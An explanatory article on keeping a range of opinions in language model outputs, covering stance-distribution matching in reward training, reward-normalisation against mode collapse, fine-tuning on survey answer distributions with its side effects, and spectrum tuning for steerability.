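A chatbot could keep both sides of a disagreement by putting them in the same reply. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers reasonable. Under distributional pluralism, each reply may take one side, but the sides appear in chosen proportions across replies. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), base models already do this to some extent, because their answers roughly follow the spread of opinions in their pretraining text.

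Dierking and colleagues propose a way to keep such proportions during reward training, which they call stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target, such as half thrift and half generosity, and the training penalises the model for departing from it. In the ideal case, the share of replies on each side becomes

new share ∝ (share under reward training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α = β / (β + η), and a smaller η means a stronger pull toward the target. In the example with β at 50, reward training alone made the advice generous 99.99% of the time. With a half-and-half target and η at 1, α is 0.98 and generosity falls to 54%. With η at 10, it falls only to 82%. If the developer instead sets the target at the original 30%, with η at 1, generosity comes to 34%. The penalty changes only how often each side appears, so reward training can still select the best thrifty replies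 and the best generous ones.

Researchers have run only a small test of the practical version, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one run, they rewarded answers that valued achievement while aiming for a two-sided spread of answers about hierarchy. The default probability of the achievement answer rose from 43% to 97%, and the distance between the hierarchy answers and their target distribution fell from 0.58 to 0.24, where zero is a perfect match. A second run, which rewarded indulgence and aimed for balance between individualism and collectivism, improved less, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the reward pushed answers away from the target.

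The method needs another language model to identify prompts that involve the disagreement and rate the stance of every sampled reply, so the result is only as good as those ratings. It also compares the target with the relevant replies as a whole, so a chatbot could meet a half-and-half target by always recommending generosity with food and thrift with money. That pattern might reflect a sensible principle or be an accident of training. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

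*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective. Maximising average reward pushes a model toward the single best outcome, and a penalty for diverging from the original model only weakens that push. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If generosity earned 1.2 and thrift 1.0, the model would advise generosity about 55% of the time. But adding the same amount to both rewards would change the split. With rewards of 10.2 and 10.0, it would be almost even.

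A developer who already has a distribution of human answers can skip the reward and train on the distribution directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a Llama model of one billion parameters and 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. In one, 54% of respondents called education spending a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. The training loss is lowest when the model gives each option the same probability as its share of the respondents:

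loss = −Σ P_people(option) × log P_model(option)

On questions left out of training, the average distance between the fine-tuned model's answers and people's was 0.13, compared with about 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, especially related ones. For instance, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

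The survey training had side effects that were hard to foresee. Afterward, the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in almost every subject shown. Jo also trained a copy on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. That copy did better on the knowledge test, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without the punchline, because the training had taught it to stop early. A similar attempt to preserve opposing morals by training on one-line answers could produce a model that favors thrift and generosity in the right proportions but can't finish a fable. These results come from one very small model, and longer training answers might avoid the problem.

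Even a model that perfectly matched the range of public opinion would serve some users badly. Someone who asks twice whether to feed a neighbour could get opposite advice, even though nothing in the situation has changed. Steerability avoids this because the user's circumstances and values can determine which lesson applies.

Sorensen and colleagues train models to be steerable as well as to produce a spread of answers. Their method, spectrum tuning, fine-tunes a base model on examples from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, individual people's judgments and random numbers. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order. The model can best predict the first output by spreading its probability over everything plausible. As more outputs appear, it predicts better by inferring which person or process produced them.

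On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were as accurate as their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. Their probabilities were usually better calibrated too. But the training replaces the usual chat format with descriptions, inputs and outputs, so it produces a model that predicts varied answers well but needs further training to become a chatbot. That training could narrow its range of answers again.
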